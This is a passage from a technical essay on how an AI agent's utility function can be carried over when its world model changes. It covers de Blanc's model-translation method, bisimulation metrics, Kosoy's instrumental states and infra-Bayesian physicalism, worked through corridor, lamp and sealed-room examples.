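Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over columns. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i / q_i)$. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that $p$ makes likely.

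De Blanc prints the sensor terms as $D(A_1 \| \phi^{-1} A_0 \phi)$ and $D(A_0 \| \phi A_1 \phi^{-1})$, but those products are undefined. In the corridor, $A_0$ has three rows and $\phi^{-1}$ has four columns, so $\phi^{-1}$ cannot multiply $A_0$ from the left. The formula above instead follows his description, in which $A_0 \phi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1 \phi^{-1}$ should be close to $A_0$.

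His first two conditions conflict when a model has a symmetry. Suppose the old model is the lamp with a red and a blue supply wire, and the new model is an exact copy of it. Swapping the colours leaves the structure unchanged, so a map that depends only on structure has to treat the two colours alike. But an isomorphism has to pair new red with either old red or old blue. Both pairings bring the sum to exactly zero, and a search from a random starting point could end at either. As before, this does no harm if swapping the colours doesn't change the old utility.

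### The corridor

For the corridor the search has 31 free numbers, 15 in $\phi$ and 16 in $\phi^{-1}$. De Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making changes that lower the sum until none helps. This can stop at a local optimum, and he found several. The best of 10 runs gave a $\phi$ with the following probabilities, set out here with one row for each new cell:

| | To old cell 1 | To old cell 2 | To old cell 3 | To old cell 4 |
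|---|---|---|---|---|
| From new cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From new cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From new cell 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| From new cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From new cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new end cells go to the old end cells, new cell 2 goes to old cell 2, and new cell 4 goes to old cell 3. The middle cell goes to old cells 2 and 3 with roughly equal probability. Since only old cell 4 had utility 1, the new right end gets utility 1 and the other cells get 0.

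The fit varies from cell to cell. The detour is exact at the right end, where stepping right from new cell 5 leaves the agent in cell 5 with or without the detour. From the middle cell, a step left actually leads to new cell 2. The detour starts with an even mixture of old cells 2 and 3, steps left to a mixture of old cells 1 and 2, and translates back. This gives new cell 2 a probability of only 0.355, which adds $\ln(1/0.355) \approx 1.04$ to the sum.

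De Blanc observes that $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are both close to the identity matrix, so an agent can translate from one model to the other and back and nearly recover its information. This is a fair description of $\phi\phi^{-1}$, which returns old cells 2 and 3 to themselves with probability about 0.85. (Multiplying the matrices gives 0.001 for one entry printed as 0.137.) But $\phi^{-1}\phi$ returns the middle cell of the new model to itself with probability only 0.276, because the old model has four states and the new one has five.

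So the method gives the sensible answer on its one test, though he says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

### Every match fails at once

In coalgebraic terms, no cell of the old corridor is behaviourally equivalent to any cell of the new one. If the agent moves four steps left and then three steps right, it ends up at the right end from any old cell, but in the fourth cell, one short of the end, from any new cell. The outputs at these two cells differ, so this one sequence of moves distinguishes all twenty pairs.

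The transfer theorem assigns no value to any of the five new cells, even if the utility on the old cells is invariant, because there is no homomorphism between the models in either direction and no behaviour occurs in both.

No cell could have a match unless every cell did. When two states match, the states that follow them match too, and the agent can walk from any cell to any other, so a single match would have given every cell one. In any model where the agent can get from every state to every other, a discrepancy in one place rules out a match anywhere. This is a problem for exact equivalence as a practical rule, since an agent usually changes its model because the old one was slightly wrong somewhere.

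### Measuring how soon a difference shows

Some of these failures are worse than others. An agent at the left end of either corridor has to walk three steps before it can tell which one it is in, while an agent in the middle may need only one. A **behavioural distance** measures how soon two states can be told apart. For a fixed discount $c$ between 0 and 1, two states are at distance $c^n$ if the shortest sequence of inputs that makes them show different outputs has length $n$. States that already show different outputs are at distance 1, and states that no sequence can tell apart are at distance 0.

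*A Complete Quantitative Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Regular Expressions* (Różowski, 2024) studies this distance for automata that accept or reject strings of letters. With $c = 1/2$, an automaton that accepts any number of a's is at distance 1/4 from one that accepts at most one a, since aa is the shortest string that separates them. The first automaton is at distance 1 from one that accepts nothing. Różowski also recalls that homomorphisms leave these distances unchanged. The distance between two states therefore depends only on their behaviours, so an agent can use it to compare states of different models.

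It also has a step-by-step form. Write $o(s)$ for the output of $s$ and $s_x$ for the state that follows input $x$. Then $d$ is the smallest solution of

$$d(s,t) = \max\{\, d_O(o(s), o(t)),\; c \cdot \max_x d(s_x, t_x) \,\}$$

where $d_O$ is 0 for equal outputs and 1 for different ones. Baldan, Bonchi and colleagues (2017), in *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics*, derive equations of this kind from the functor. They first find a way to turn any distance on states into a distance on one-step behaviours, and then look for a distance on states that agrees with its own one-step version. For a suitable functor with a final coalgebra, the resulting distance is zero exactly when two states are behaviourally equivalent.

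The corridor shows how the equation works. Compare each old cell with the new cell of the same number. A step right from cell 3 leads to the old right end but only to new cell 4, so the outputs differ after one step and $d(3,3) = c$. From cell 2, a step right leads to that pair, so $d(2,2) = c \cdot c = c^2$. From cell 1, a step right leads to the pair of second cells, so $d(1,1) = c^3$. The remaining distances follow in the same way, with the right half of the corridor mirroring the left:

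| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | $c^3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New cell 2 | 1 | $c^2$ | $c$ | 1 |
| New cell 3 | 1 | $c$ | $c$ | 1 |
| New cell 4 | 1 | $c$ | $c^2$ | 1 |
| New cell 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $c^3$ |

The smallest distance in each row marks the nearest old cell. The ends match the ends, new cell 2 matches old cell 2, new cell 4 matches old cell 3, and the middle cell ties between old cells 2 and 3. This agrees with de Blanc's $\phi$, which has a mixture of 0.503 and 0.496 where the distances tie. The two methods share the idea of bisimulation but compute quite different things, so the agreement is some evidence that his answer is not just an accident of the search. However, this is the only example, and it is very symmetrical.

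### From distances to utilities

When two states are at distance zero, an invariant utility gives them the same number. The natural weakening is to require that nearby states get nearby numbers. Suppose the utilities of two states may differ by at most their distance. (Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant 1.) Then every old state $s$ limits the utility of a new state $t$, and together the limits are

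$$\max_s\, [U_0(s) - d(s,t)] \;\le\; U_1(t) \;\le\; \min_s\, [U_0(s) + d(s,t)]$$

Take $c = 1/2$, so that $c^2 = 0.25$ and $c^3 = 0.125$. New cell 5 is at distance 0.125 from old cell 4, which has utility 1, so its utility lies between 0.875 and 1.125. It is at distance 1 from the other old cells, which have utility 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. The overlap is [0.875, 1]. New cell 2 is at distance 0.25 from old cell 2, which has utility 0, so it can have at most 0.25. It is at distance 1 from old cell 4, so it must have at least $1 - 1 = 0$. The other cells work the same way:

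| New cell | Utilities allowed, $c = 0.5$ | Utilities allowed, $c = 0.9$ | Utility under $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0.125] | [0, 0.729] | 0 |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.81] | 0 |
| 3 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.9] | 0 |
| 4 | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.81] | 0 |
| 5 | [0.875, 1] | [0.271, 1] | 1 |

If the old utility function itself obeys the rule, the triangle inequality ensures that the limits never contradict one another. With $c = 0.5$, the agent doesn't know the exact utility of any new cell, but it can still act because it knows that the right end is the best one.

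With $c = 0.9$, the agent can't even be sure that the right end beats the middle cell. The lower limit for the right end is $1 - c^3$ and the upper limit for the middle cell is $c$, so the right end is sure to win only if $c + c^3 < 1$, which means $c$ below about 0.68. De Blanc mentions, as a stretch, that the agent might prefer to stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. The rule permits that preference if $c^2 + c^3 > 1$, which means $c$ above about 0.755.

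A small error matters less in a larger model. If a corridor of 100 cells turns out to have 101, then with $c = 0.9$ the right end has a utility of at least 0.9999, and no other cell can have more than $0.9^{49} \approx 0.006$. The distances are small because, from most cells, it takes many steps to detect the error.

The rule is a weaker claim than the transfer theorem and has weaker support. The theorem holds because no observation can distinguish equivalent states. But observations do distinguish states at distance 0.125 after three steps, and an agent could reasonably care a great deal about what happens on the third step.

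The difficulty is plainer if the agent's goal was to stand in old cell 3. One step left is enough to distinguish old cells 2 and 3, so with $c = 0.5$ they are at distance 0.5, and their utilities of 0 and 1 differ by more than the rule allows. The agent has to relax the rule and let utilities differ by up to twice the distance. The limits are then [0.5, 1] for new cell 4 and [0, 1] for new cell 3, and the second range gives no information. Under $\phi$, new cell 4 gets 1 and new cell 3 gets 0.496, so the agent goes to new cell 4.

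But old cell 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and in the longer corridor these are different cells. The distance puts old cell 3 closest to new cell 4 because the right end is nearer and shows up sooner in the observations. An agent that had cared about being one step from the right end would want new cell 4, while one that had cared about being two steps from the left end would want new cell 3. Both would have had the same old utility function, which gave 1 to old cell 3 and 0 to the rest.

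### Chance and rewards

If transitions between states are random, the equation for $d$ needs a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. Each way of turning one distribution into the other moves some amount of probability from each state $s$ to each state $t$. The Kantorovich distance is the smallest possible total of these amounts, each multiplied by $d(s,t)$.

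Consider again the lamp that a press always turns off when lit, and lights with probability 0.9 when dark. Suppose tests show that the true probability is 0.89. No state of the corrected model is behaviourally equivalent to an old one. Let $x$ be the distance between the old and new lit states and $y$ the distance between the dark ones. A press leads from lit to dark for certain, so $x = cy$. From the dark states, the cheapest plan matches 0.89 of lit with lit and 0.1 of dark with dark, and moves the remaining 0.01 from lit to dark at a cost of 1 per unit:

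$$y = c\,(0.89\,x + 0.1\,y + 0.01)$$

With $c = 0.5$ this gives $y \approx 0.0069$ and $x \approx 0.0034$. If the old lit state had utility 1 and the old dark state 0, the new lit state has utility at least 0.9966 and the new dark state at most 0.0069. A tiny correction to the model makes a tiny difference to the values, as de Blanc's third condition requires.

In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2004), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup raised the same concern about decision processes with rewards. The probabilities in such models usually come from experiments or estimates, and a small change in an estimate can separate states that were bisimilar. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* likewise notes that two states with the same transitions fall into different classes if their rewards differ at all.

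The metric that Ferns and colleagues propose is the smallest solution of

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \big( c_R\, |r(s,a) - r(t,a)| + c_T\, K_d(P_{s,a}, P_{t,a}) \big)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P_{s,a}$ is the distribution over next states, $K_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, and the weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ are positive and add up to at most 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the discount factor $\gamma$ for future rewards is no larger than $c_T$, the best obtainable values satisfy

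$$c_R\, |V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

The proof computes $V^*$ in rounds, starting from zero everywhere. The Kantorovich distance between two distributions equals the largest gap between their expected values over all functions that vary no faster than $d$. At each round the current value function, suitably scaled, is one of those functions, so the Kantorovich distance limits how much the expected future values of two states can differ. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives the bound for the next round.

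Here the corridor rule is a theorem. The metric compares states partly by their rewards, so states that are close under it must have similar long-term values. In the corridor, the rule was an assumption because nothing connected the metric to the agent's utility.

Ferns and colleagues compared states within one process, but an agent changing its model needs to compare states across two. Tao, Xu and You (2025) define a metric for this in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, for models that share a set of actions. They prove that $|V_1^*(s) - V_2^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$ for a state $s$ of one model and $t$ of the other, with the weights set to $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma$. They also prove a triangle inequality across three models, so the total error over a series of revisions is at most the sum of the errors from each one.

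Their follow-up paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), has a result that looks made for the ontological crisis. Suppose the agent has an optimal policy for the old model, and in each new state it acts as it would have acted in the nearest old state. Compared with the best policy for the new model, it then loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{t}\, \min_{s}\, d(s,t)$$

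The map goes from new states to old, as in de Blanc's method. But the definition of $d$ uses the rewards of both models, and an agent in an ontological crisis has no reward function for the new one. If it had one, it wouldn't need to transfer anything. The theorem applies only if the reward is itself an observable output. Otherwise the agent has to leave rewards out and compare outputs, as in the corridor, which loses the guarantee.

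### Choices behind the number

A metric needs everything that exact equivalence needed, plus several further choices. One is the discount $c$, which in the corridor determined whether the agent could still be sure of its goal. An agent that discounts future rewards could use the same factor for $c$. But Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) note in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* that people often discount for mathematical convenience, not because they have a time preference of that form.

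Dropping the discount does not avoid the choice. When outputs are simply equal or different, as in the corridor, Baldan and colleagues show that $c = 1$ makes every distance 0 or 1, so the distance again only tests exact equivalence. With rewards, the equation for $d$ may have infinitely many solutions when $\gamma = 1$. Zurek and colleagues get a unique answer by defining the distance as the value of a game. In each round, a challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, a matcher picks the best reply from the other state, and the challenger collects the difference in rewards. The total, and so the distance, can be infinite.

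The comparison also depends on how we measure the distance between outputs. The choice hardly matters for a lamp, but it does for de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, whose outputs are thermometer readings. If any two different readings are at distance 1, then 20.0 and 20.1 degrees are as far apart as 20 and 90, and a new model that predicts readings a tenth of a degree higher has no state near any old one. Making the distance proportional to the difference in degrees fixes this, but it also makes the agent treat a tenth of a degree around freezing as no more important than any other, so someone worried about frozen pipes would choose a different scale.

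The weights on rewards and transitions can change which old state is nearest. Suppose a new state $t$ differs from old state $s_1$ only in its immediate reward, which is 0.2 higher or lower. It differs from old state $s_2$ only in its probability of leading to a state with reward 1 forever instead of one with reward 0 forever, which is higher by 0.1. With $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, the distance to $s_1$ is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ and the distance to $s_2$ is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so $s_1$ is nearer. With both weights at 0.5, the distances are 0.1 and 0.05, so $s_2$ is nearer.

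The formula also takes the worst case over all actions and compares actions by their labels. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* criticises both choices. Actions with the same label may do very different things in two states, and an action the agent would never take can still increase the distance between them. The paper instead compares states only under a particular policy, and the resulting distance bounds the difference between their values under that policy. In a crisis this is circular, because the agent needs utilities before it can choose a policy.

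## Can a utility be defined for every model from the start?

De Blanc's search and the behavioural distances are both ways to carry a utility from one model to the next. An agent would not need to do this if its utility already covered every model it might adopt. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, develops this idea for an agent with fixed sets of actions and observations. Her rewards, which are utilities the agent collects at every step, can depend on things the agent does not perceive. In her example, Alice, in Dominica, gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and may never see the result. AIXI's utility on percepts also covers every model, but it would make Alice care about the news from Africa instead of the person.

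### A reward that no agent can learn to earn

Defining utility by attaching rewards to the hidden states of a partially observable decision process can make the best policy impossible to learn, as Kosoy's first example shows. There is a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent has two actions, plus and minus. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent has only one possible observation, so no experience can favour either hypothesis, yet the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

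Suppose the agent finds the two hypotheses equally likely and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Whatever it does, it expects a reward of 1/2 at every step, for a total of 5. A reference agent that knew the true hypothesis from the beginning would get $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$. The difference between these totals is the agent's regret, and learning cannot reduce it here.

Kosoy shows that replacing the hidden reward with the agent's estimate of it, given everything the agent has seen, leaves the agent's expected total unchanged but distorts the comparison with the reference agent. In the example, the estimate is always 1/2, so even the reference agent appears to earn only 5, and the regret seems to be zero.

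She compares this to Alice valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves exactly the same with or without it. Only a constant utility is invariant in this case, as in a decision process with no outputs.

### Building the instrumental states

Kosoy's remedy is to attach rewards to the observations a state would produce in response to the agent's actions. She calls a full description of these responses an **instrumental state** and builds the set of all instrumental states one step at a time.

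With no steps left, there is nothing to describe, so the space $IS_0$ is a single point. A point $\theta$ of $IS_{n+1}$ gives a pair for each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$\theta_{ao} = (\lambda v, \lambda), \qquad \lambda \in [0,1], \quad v \in IS_n$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability of seeing $o$ after doing $a$, and $v$ is the agent's $n$-step state afterwards. For each action, the probabilities of the observations must add up to 1. If $\lambda = 0$, the pair is $(0,0)$, since an impossible observation needs no next state.

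Storing $\lambda v$ instead of $v$ makes averages agree with Bayes' rule. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be in state $x$ or state $y$. In state $x$ it is certain to show lit and moves to $v$. In state $y$ it shows lit with probability 1/2 and then moves to $w$. Averaging the two pairs gives a probability of 3/4 for lit and a weighted next state of $\frac12 v + \frac14 w$. Dividing by 3/4 gives $\frac23 v + \frac13 w$. These are the weights Bayes' rule gives, because seeing the lamp lit makes $x$ twice as likely as $y$.

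Each $IS_n$ is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its points, which represents a lottery between them. For a lamp with one button, $IS_1$ is the line segment of possible probabilities that the output is lit, and $IS_2$ is the set of probability distributions over the four possible pairs of outputs. With two buttons, $IS_1$ is a square, with one axis per button for the probability that the output is lit when that button is pressed.

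A forgetting map from $IS_{n+1}$ to $IS_n$ drops the last step. These maps link the spaces in a chain:

$$IS_0 \leftarrow IS_1 \leftarrow IS_2 \leftarrow \dots$$

The inverse limit $IS_\omega$ is the set of infinite sequences $(\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots)$ in which each $\theta_n$ is what remains of $\theta_{n+1}$ after forgetting. Each such sequence gives the probability of every observation after every history, so it fully describes a random environment. Applying the same construction to the deterministic lamp's functor gives sets of increasingly long finite sequences of lit and dark. The limit of these sets is the set of infinite sequences, which is the lamp's final coalgebra.

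### Is the limit a final coalgebra?

Let $T(s', o \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and observation $o$. Every decision process with the given actions and observations has exactly one map $I_T$ from its states to $IS_\omega$ that satisfies

$$I_T(s)_{ao} = \Big( \sum_{s'} T(s', o \mid s, a)\, I_T(s'),\; \sum_{s'} T(s', o \mid s, a) \Big)$$

The first entry is the sum of the next states' behaviours, weighted by probability, and the second is the probability of $o$. Given a function $R$ on $IS_\omega$, the agent can assign the reward $R(I_T(s))$ to any state $s$ of any such model. This reward has the same form as the utility $u(\text{beh}(s))$ in the transfer theorem.

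Whether $IS_\omega$ is a final coalgebra depends on what counts as a system. It is one for systems whose states form a convex set and whose steps respect averages, though Kosoy doesn't describe it that way. The step map of such a system determines the $n$-step behaviour of each state for every $n$, so there is at most one homomorphism into $IS_\omega$. That homomorphism exists because an infinite-horizon step consists entirely of its finite-horizon versions. A decision process becomes such a system when we use its belief states (probability distributions over its hidden states) as the states.

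But $IS_\omega$ is not final for the decision processes themselves. Of the two lamps that settle by a coin toss, one makes the toss at the second press and the other at the first. Their starting states are not behaviourally equivalent, but $I_T$ sends both to the same point.

This is an improvement for an agent's purposes. $IS_\omega$ also separates a lamp that is permanently lit or permanently dark from one that flickers at random, because the chance of seeing the lamp lit twice in a row is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. Kosoy proves that for any two different points of $IS_\omega$, some policy gives different probabilities of observations from them. Two hidden states therefore share an instrumental state exactly when no experiment could tell them apart, even with many repetitions.

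### Why the reward has to respect averages

Kosoy requires $R$ to be continuous and affine. Affine means that the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards:

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

Her reason is that a mixture of two instrumental states is empirically the same as a lottery between them. Expected utility theory gives the lottery the average of their values, so the mixture must have that value too. Otherwise the reward would again depend on something unobservable.

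The condition rules out some utilities that the transfer theorem allows. Imagine a box with a round button and a square button. The first press of either makes a light flash green or red, and after that the light is always red. There are four deterministic types of box, which we can write GG, GR, RG and RR, with the round button's colour first. If a box is equally likely to be GG or RR, either button gives green with probability 1/2. The same is true if it is equally likely to be GR or RG. Nobody can make both first presses, so the two lotteries are the same point of $IS_\omega$, and

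$$R(\text{GG}) + R(\text{RR}) = R(\text{GR}) + R(\text{RG})$$

A utility that gives 1 to boxes whose buttons agree and 0 to the others violates this equation. The transfer theorem still allows it because the four boxes behave differently.

Continuity requires environments that agree for long enough to have nearly equal rewards. A reward of 1 for lamps that eventually burn out and 0 for lamps that never do is not continuous, because a lamp can agree with an everlasting one for any number of presses before it burns out.

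Theorem 1 connects these conditions to experiments. Kosoy defines an experiment as a policy that can choose to stop, and does so with probability 1 in every environment, together with a bounded score for each history the policy can produce. She proves that the expected score of any experiment is a continuous affine function on $IS_\omega$. Conversely, every continuous affine $R$ with values between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. The agent can therefore always get an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state it was in when the experiment began.

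The converse is more surprising, and its proof constructs the experiment. For a reward that depends on only one step, the agent picks an action at random, with probability proportional to how much the reward depends on that action. If $R$ is 0.8 times the round button's chance of green plus 0.2 times the square button's, the agent presses the round button with probability 0.8 and the square one with probability 0.2, and scores 1 for green. For longer finite horizons, the agent repeats this at each step. By continuity, a reward with no finite horizon is the limit of finite-horizon approximations. The agent therefore chooses at random which correction from one approximation to the next to measure, and scales up the score to compensate.

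Kosoy illustrates the result with Clippy, a machine that wants paperclips. Clippy stands outside a box that contains scrap metal, mice that wreak havoc, and mechanical arms that respond to levers on the outside. The levers make sounds that give some idea of what is happening. Opening a shutter lets Clippy see the metal, but also makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have made. Clippy's reward depends on what it would see if it looked. It can learn to use the levers by opening the shutter now and then, but to have paperclips it must keep the shutter closed most of the time.

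This kind of reward is also learnable. Kosoy considers a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's metal but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it must weigh some balls to find out which states are good. For problems like this, with visible states and no irreversible mistakes, she bounds the regret by a constant times the cube root of $(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the constant depends on the problem. The bound goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The bound assumes that the weighing experiment has a bounded expected length, which Theorem 1 alone does not guarantee.

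### Extending an old reward

Someone still has to specify $R$ on all of $IS_\omega$. An agent in an ontological crisis has only the old utility, which fixes $R$ at the points that correspond to old states. Kosoy raises the problem of extending $R$ to the other points but leaves it open.

Sometimes no extension exists, as with the agent that wants the two buttons to agree, but more often there are too many. Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor receives an observation with each step and walks four steps left, then four steps right. If it starts from the old right end, it sees a series of observations that it would not see from any other cell, old or new. Scoring that series 1 and the series from the other old cells 0 reproduces the old utility exactly. But the new right end also has its own series, which can have any score. Requiring the utility to be affine and continuous therefore does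 not ensure that the agent values the right end of the longer corridor.

One of Kosoy's suggestions is to choose the extension that varies least, meaning that its linear part has the smallest norm. She notes that this choice is usually not unique, because the natural distance here, unlike Euclidean distance, does not come from an inner product. For example, suppose we know only that a linear function $f(x,y) = \alpha x + \beta y$ has the value 1 at $(1,1)$, so $\alpha + \beta = 1$. With Euclidean distance, the least steep choice is $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$. If the length of $(x,y)$ is instead the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$, the steepness is $|\alpha| + |\beta|$, and every choice with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 ties for least steep.

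Her other suggestion is Occam's razor. By Theorem 1, a program for the experiment and its score describes the reward, so the agent could use the extension with the shortest program, or average over extensions with more weight on simple ones. This would exclude the contrived eight-step score, but two much simpler experiments also fit the old corridor:

| Starting cell | Step left, then right; score 1 for seeing the right end | Step left twice; score 1 for being in between both times |
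|---|---|---|
| Old cells 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 1 | 1 |
| New cells 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 1 |
| New cell 5 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column sends the agent to the right end of the longer corridor. The last column rewards being at least three steps from the left end, so stopping one cell short of the right end is just as good. Both experiments take two steps, so which one is simpler may depend on the programming language.

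Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's method yields her kind of reward. If one new state behaves like a lottery between two others, its reward has to be the average of theirs. She sees no reason why his translation would satisfy this condition, and his search doesn't require it. But her doubt doesn't affect his example, because his utilities for the five new cells are the ones in the middle column.

### When the agent dies

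Instrumental states describe an endless exchange of actions and observations, so it isn't obvious how they can represent the agent's death. Kosoy tries adding an observation that the agent receives forever after it dies and never before. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state, which has one fixed reward.

Her example of what goes wrong is a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of the bullets. Suppose the reward is 1 per step while the client lives and 0 afterwards, and let $d$ be the robot's reward for being dead. If $d = 0$, saving the client earns the robot nothing after its own death, so it has no reason to make the sacrifice. If $d$ is above 0, it may block the bullets, but a robot whose client has already died will also want to destroy itself. No value of $d$ makes the reward after the robot's death depend on whether the client survived.

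The agent could also expect to carry on as a "ghost" that sees the world but cannot act on it. A camera feed, for example, might have a simple continuation after the machine watching it shuts down. Different deaths could then have different rewards, but Kosoy considers this fragile. She could also allow many dead states that look the same but have different rewards, but this brings back the problem of her first example. She would prefer to let the agent consult an external advisor who knows which actions are irreversible. The reward on dead states could then be arbitrary, while the reward on living ones would still depend only on the instrumental state. She leaves the formal treatment for later work.

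### A domain made of computations

Kosoy's later work changes the domain of the utility. $IS_\omega$ depends on the agent's actions and observations, so an agent that gains a sensor needs a new reward function. $IS_\omega$ also describes the world from the agent's point of view. Kosoy explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan (2022), that events before the agent existed have no meaning in such a description.

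*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) assigns value to computations instead. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of possible assignments of outputs to a given collection of programs. The agent's loss function, a utility with the sign reversed, takes a pair $(y, \alpha)$, where $y$ is an element of $\Gamma$ and $\alpha$ is the set of elements physically indistinguishable from $y$, including $y$ itself. For example, if something in the world depends on the result of $7 \times 9$, every element of $\alpha$ gives 63. Otherwise, $\alpha$ also contains elements that give other answers.

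Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, which are not part of the pair. A procedure called the bridge transform uses the hypothesis to work out which computations the world runs. It counts a program as running to the extent that the world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp would light with probability 0.5 if a program returned 0 and 0.8 if it returned 1. The bridge transform then gives a probability of at least 0.3 that the program is running. For this to work, the agent's beliefs must be sets of probability distributions (called "infra-Bayesian" beliefs), because with a single distribution the transform counts almost every program as running.

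In discussing the ontological crisis, Kosoy and Appel consider equipping each hypothesis with a map from its physical states to a fixed ontology in which the values are defined. This map goes in the same direction as de Blanc's $\phi$ and the homomorphisms into $O_0$. They reject the approach because a simplicity prior would then give far too much weight to strange hypotheses. Once a hypothesis includes a rule for finding paperclips, it takes little extra complexity to add that a constant of physics doubles whenever all the paperclips are red.

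The new domain removes the difficulty about death for agents that care about more than their own experience. The bodyguard's loss can depend on whether the world runs the computations that make up the client's life, which can continue after the robot's own program stops. Since the domain isn't defined in terms of any agent's actions or observations, two agents with different bodies can have the same loss function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) counts this as an advantage for defining what it means for an AI system to share a person's goals.

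The original version implied the monotonicity principle, which holds that running more computations can never be worse. The principle arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about its experiences of a red room and a green room. The principle requires that having neither experience is the worst case and having both is the best. For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome, and no world can be worse than no world at all. But people do think that some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, and Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the theory. The 2025 paper removes the principle by keeping only the beliefs that claim the fewest running computations. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and warned that it would break the rule that a more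 detailed model of the world can only sharpen the agent's beliefs about which programs run.

The theory handles an old utility through a program that simulates the old model. A history of the old model counts as real if it fits the agent's observations and the world runs the simulation's steps along it. The loss is that of the best real history, assuming the worst possible continuation wherever that history breaks off. This brings back the problem of exact matching in de Blanc's corridor. An agent that walks from one end of the five-cell corridor to the other spends three steps between the ends, but the four-cell model allows only two. The real histories therefore stop at that point, and the agent has to assume the worst about everything afterwards. Kosoy and Appel let the old model leave some events to "nature", so a modeller could avoid this by specifying that a step sometimes fails, but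 would have to think of it beforehand.

Moving from classical to quantum physics is even harder. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* assumes an ordinary set of physical states. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends it to the quantum case and describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

In a comment on the 2021 paper, Kosoy says that the paper solves the problem of identifying the right ontology by asserting that it consists of pairs of computational facts. This leaves open which program expresses a given value. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that maximises diamond. The designer could define diamond by its chemical properties in a classical theory or by its molecular structure in a quantum one. The two definitions might agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel say that neither is the right one.

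## Can two worlds behave alike and still differ in value?

The transfer theorem covers only invariant utilities, which give the same number to any two states that behave alike. It gives no reason to think that an agent's values are invariant. Most of the agents discussed so far wanted something they could see, such as a lit lamp or the right end of a corridor. Invariance is a minor restriction for them, but a serious one for an agent that cares about someone it will never see again.

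### A person in a sealed room

An agent sits in the dark outside a windowless room that nobody will ever open again. A generator powers the room. At each step the agent can wait, or it can pull a lever that permanently diverts the power to a lamp on its side of the wall. In one model, a person lives in the room and flourishes as long as the power lasts. In the other model, the room is empty.

The functor is $\{\text{lit}, \text{dark}\} \times S^I$, where the inputs $I$ are wait and pull. Write $P$ for the dark state with the person in the room, $E$ for the dark state with the empty room, and $L$ for the state in which the lamp is lit and nobody is alive in the room. The steps are

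$$c(P) = (\text{dark};\ \text{wait} \mapsto P,\ \text{pull} \mapsto L)$$

$$c(E) = (\text{dark};\ \text{wait} \mapsto E,\ \text{pull} \mapsto L)$$

$$c(L) = (\text{lit};\ \text{wait} \mapsto L,\ \text{pull} \mapsto L)$$

The map that sends $P$ to $E$ and $L$ to itself is a homomorphism, so $P$ and $E$ are behaviourally equivalent. Adding detail about the person's life doesn't separate them. If we split $P$ into a state where the person reads and one where they sleep, with each wait leading from one to the other, both states would still be dark until the agent pulls the lever and lit from then on.

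Suppose the agent gives $P$ utility 10, $L$ utility 1 and $E$ utility 0, and cares about the state it ends up in. It should wait if there is a person in the room and pull the lever if the room is empty. An invariant utility has to give $P$ and $E$ the same number $v$. If $v$ is above 1, the agent waits in the dark even when the room is empty. If $v$ is below 1, it pulls the lever even when there is a person in the room, and the person dies. No value of $v$ gives the right action in both models.

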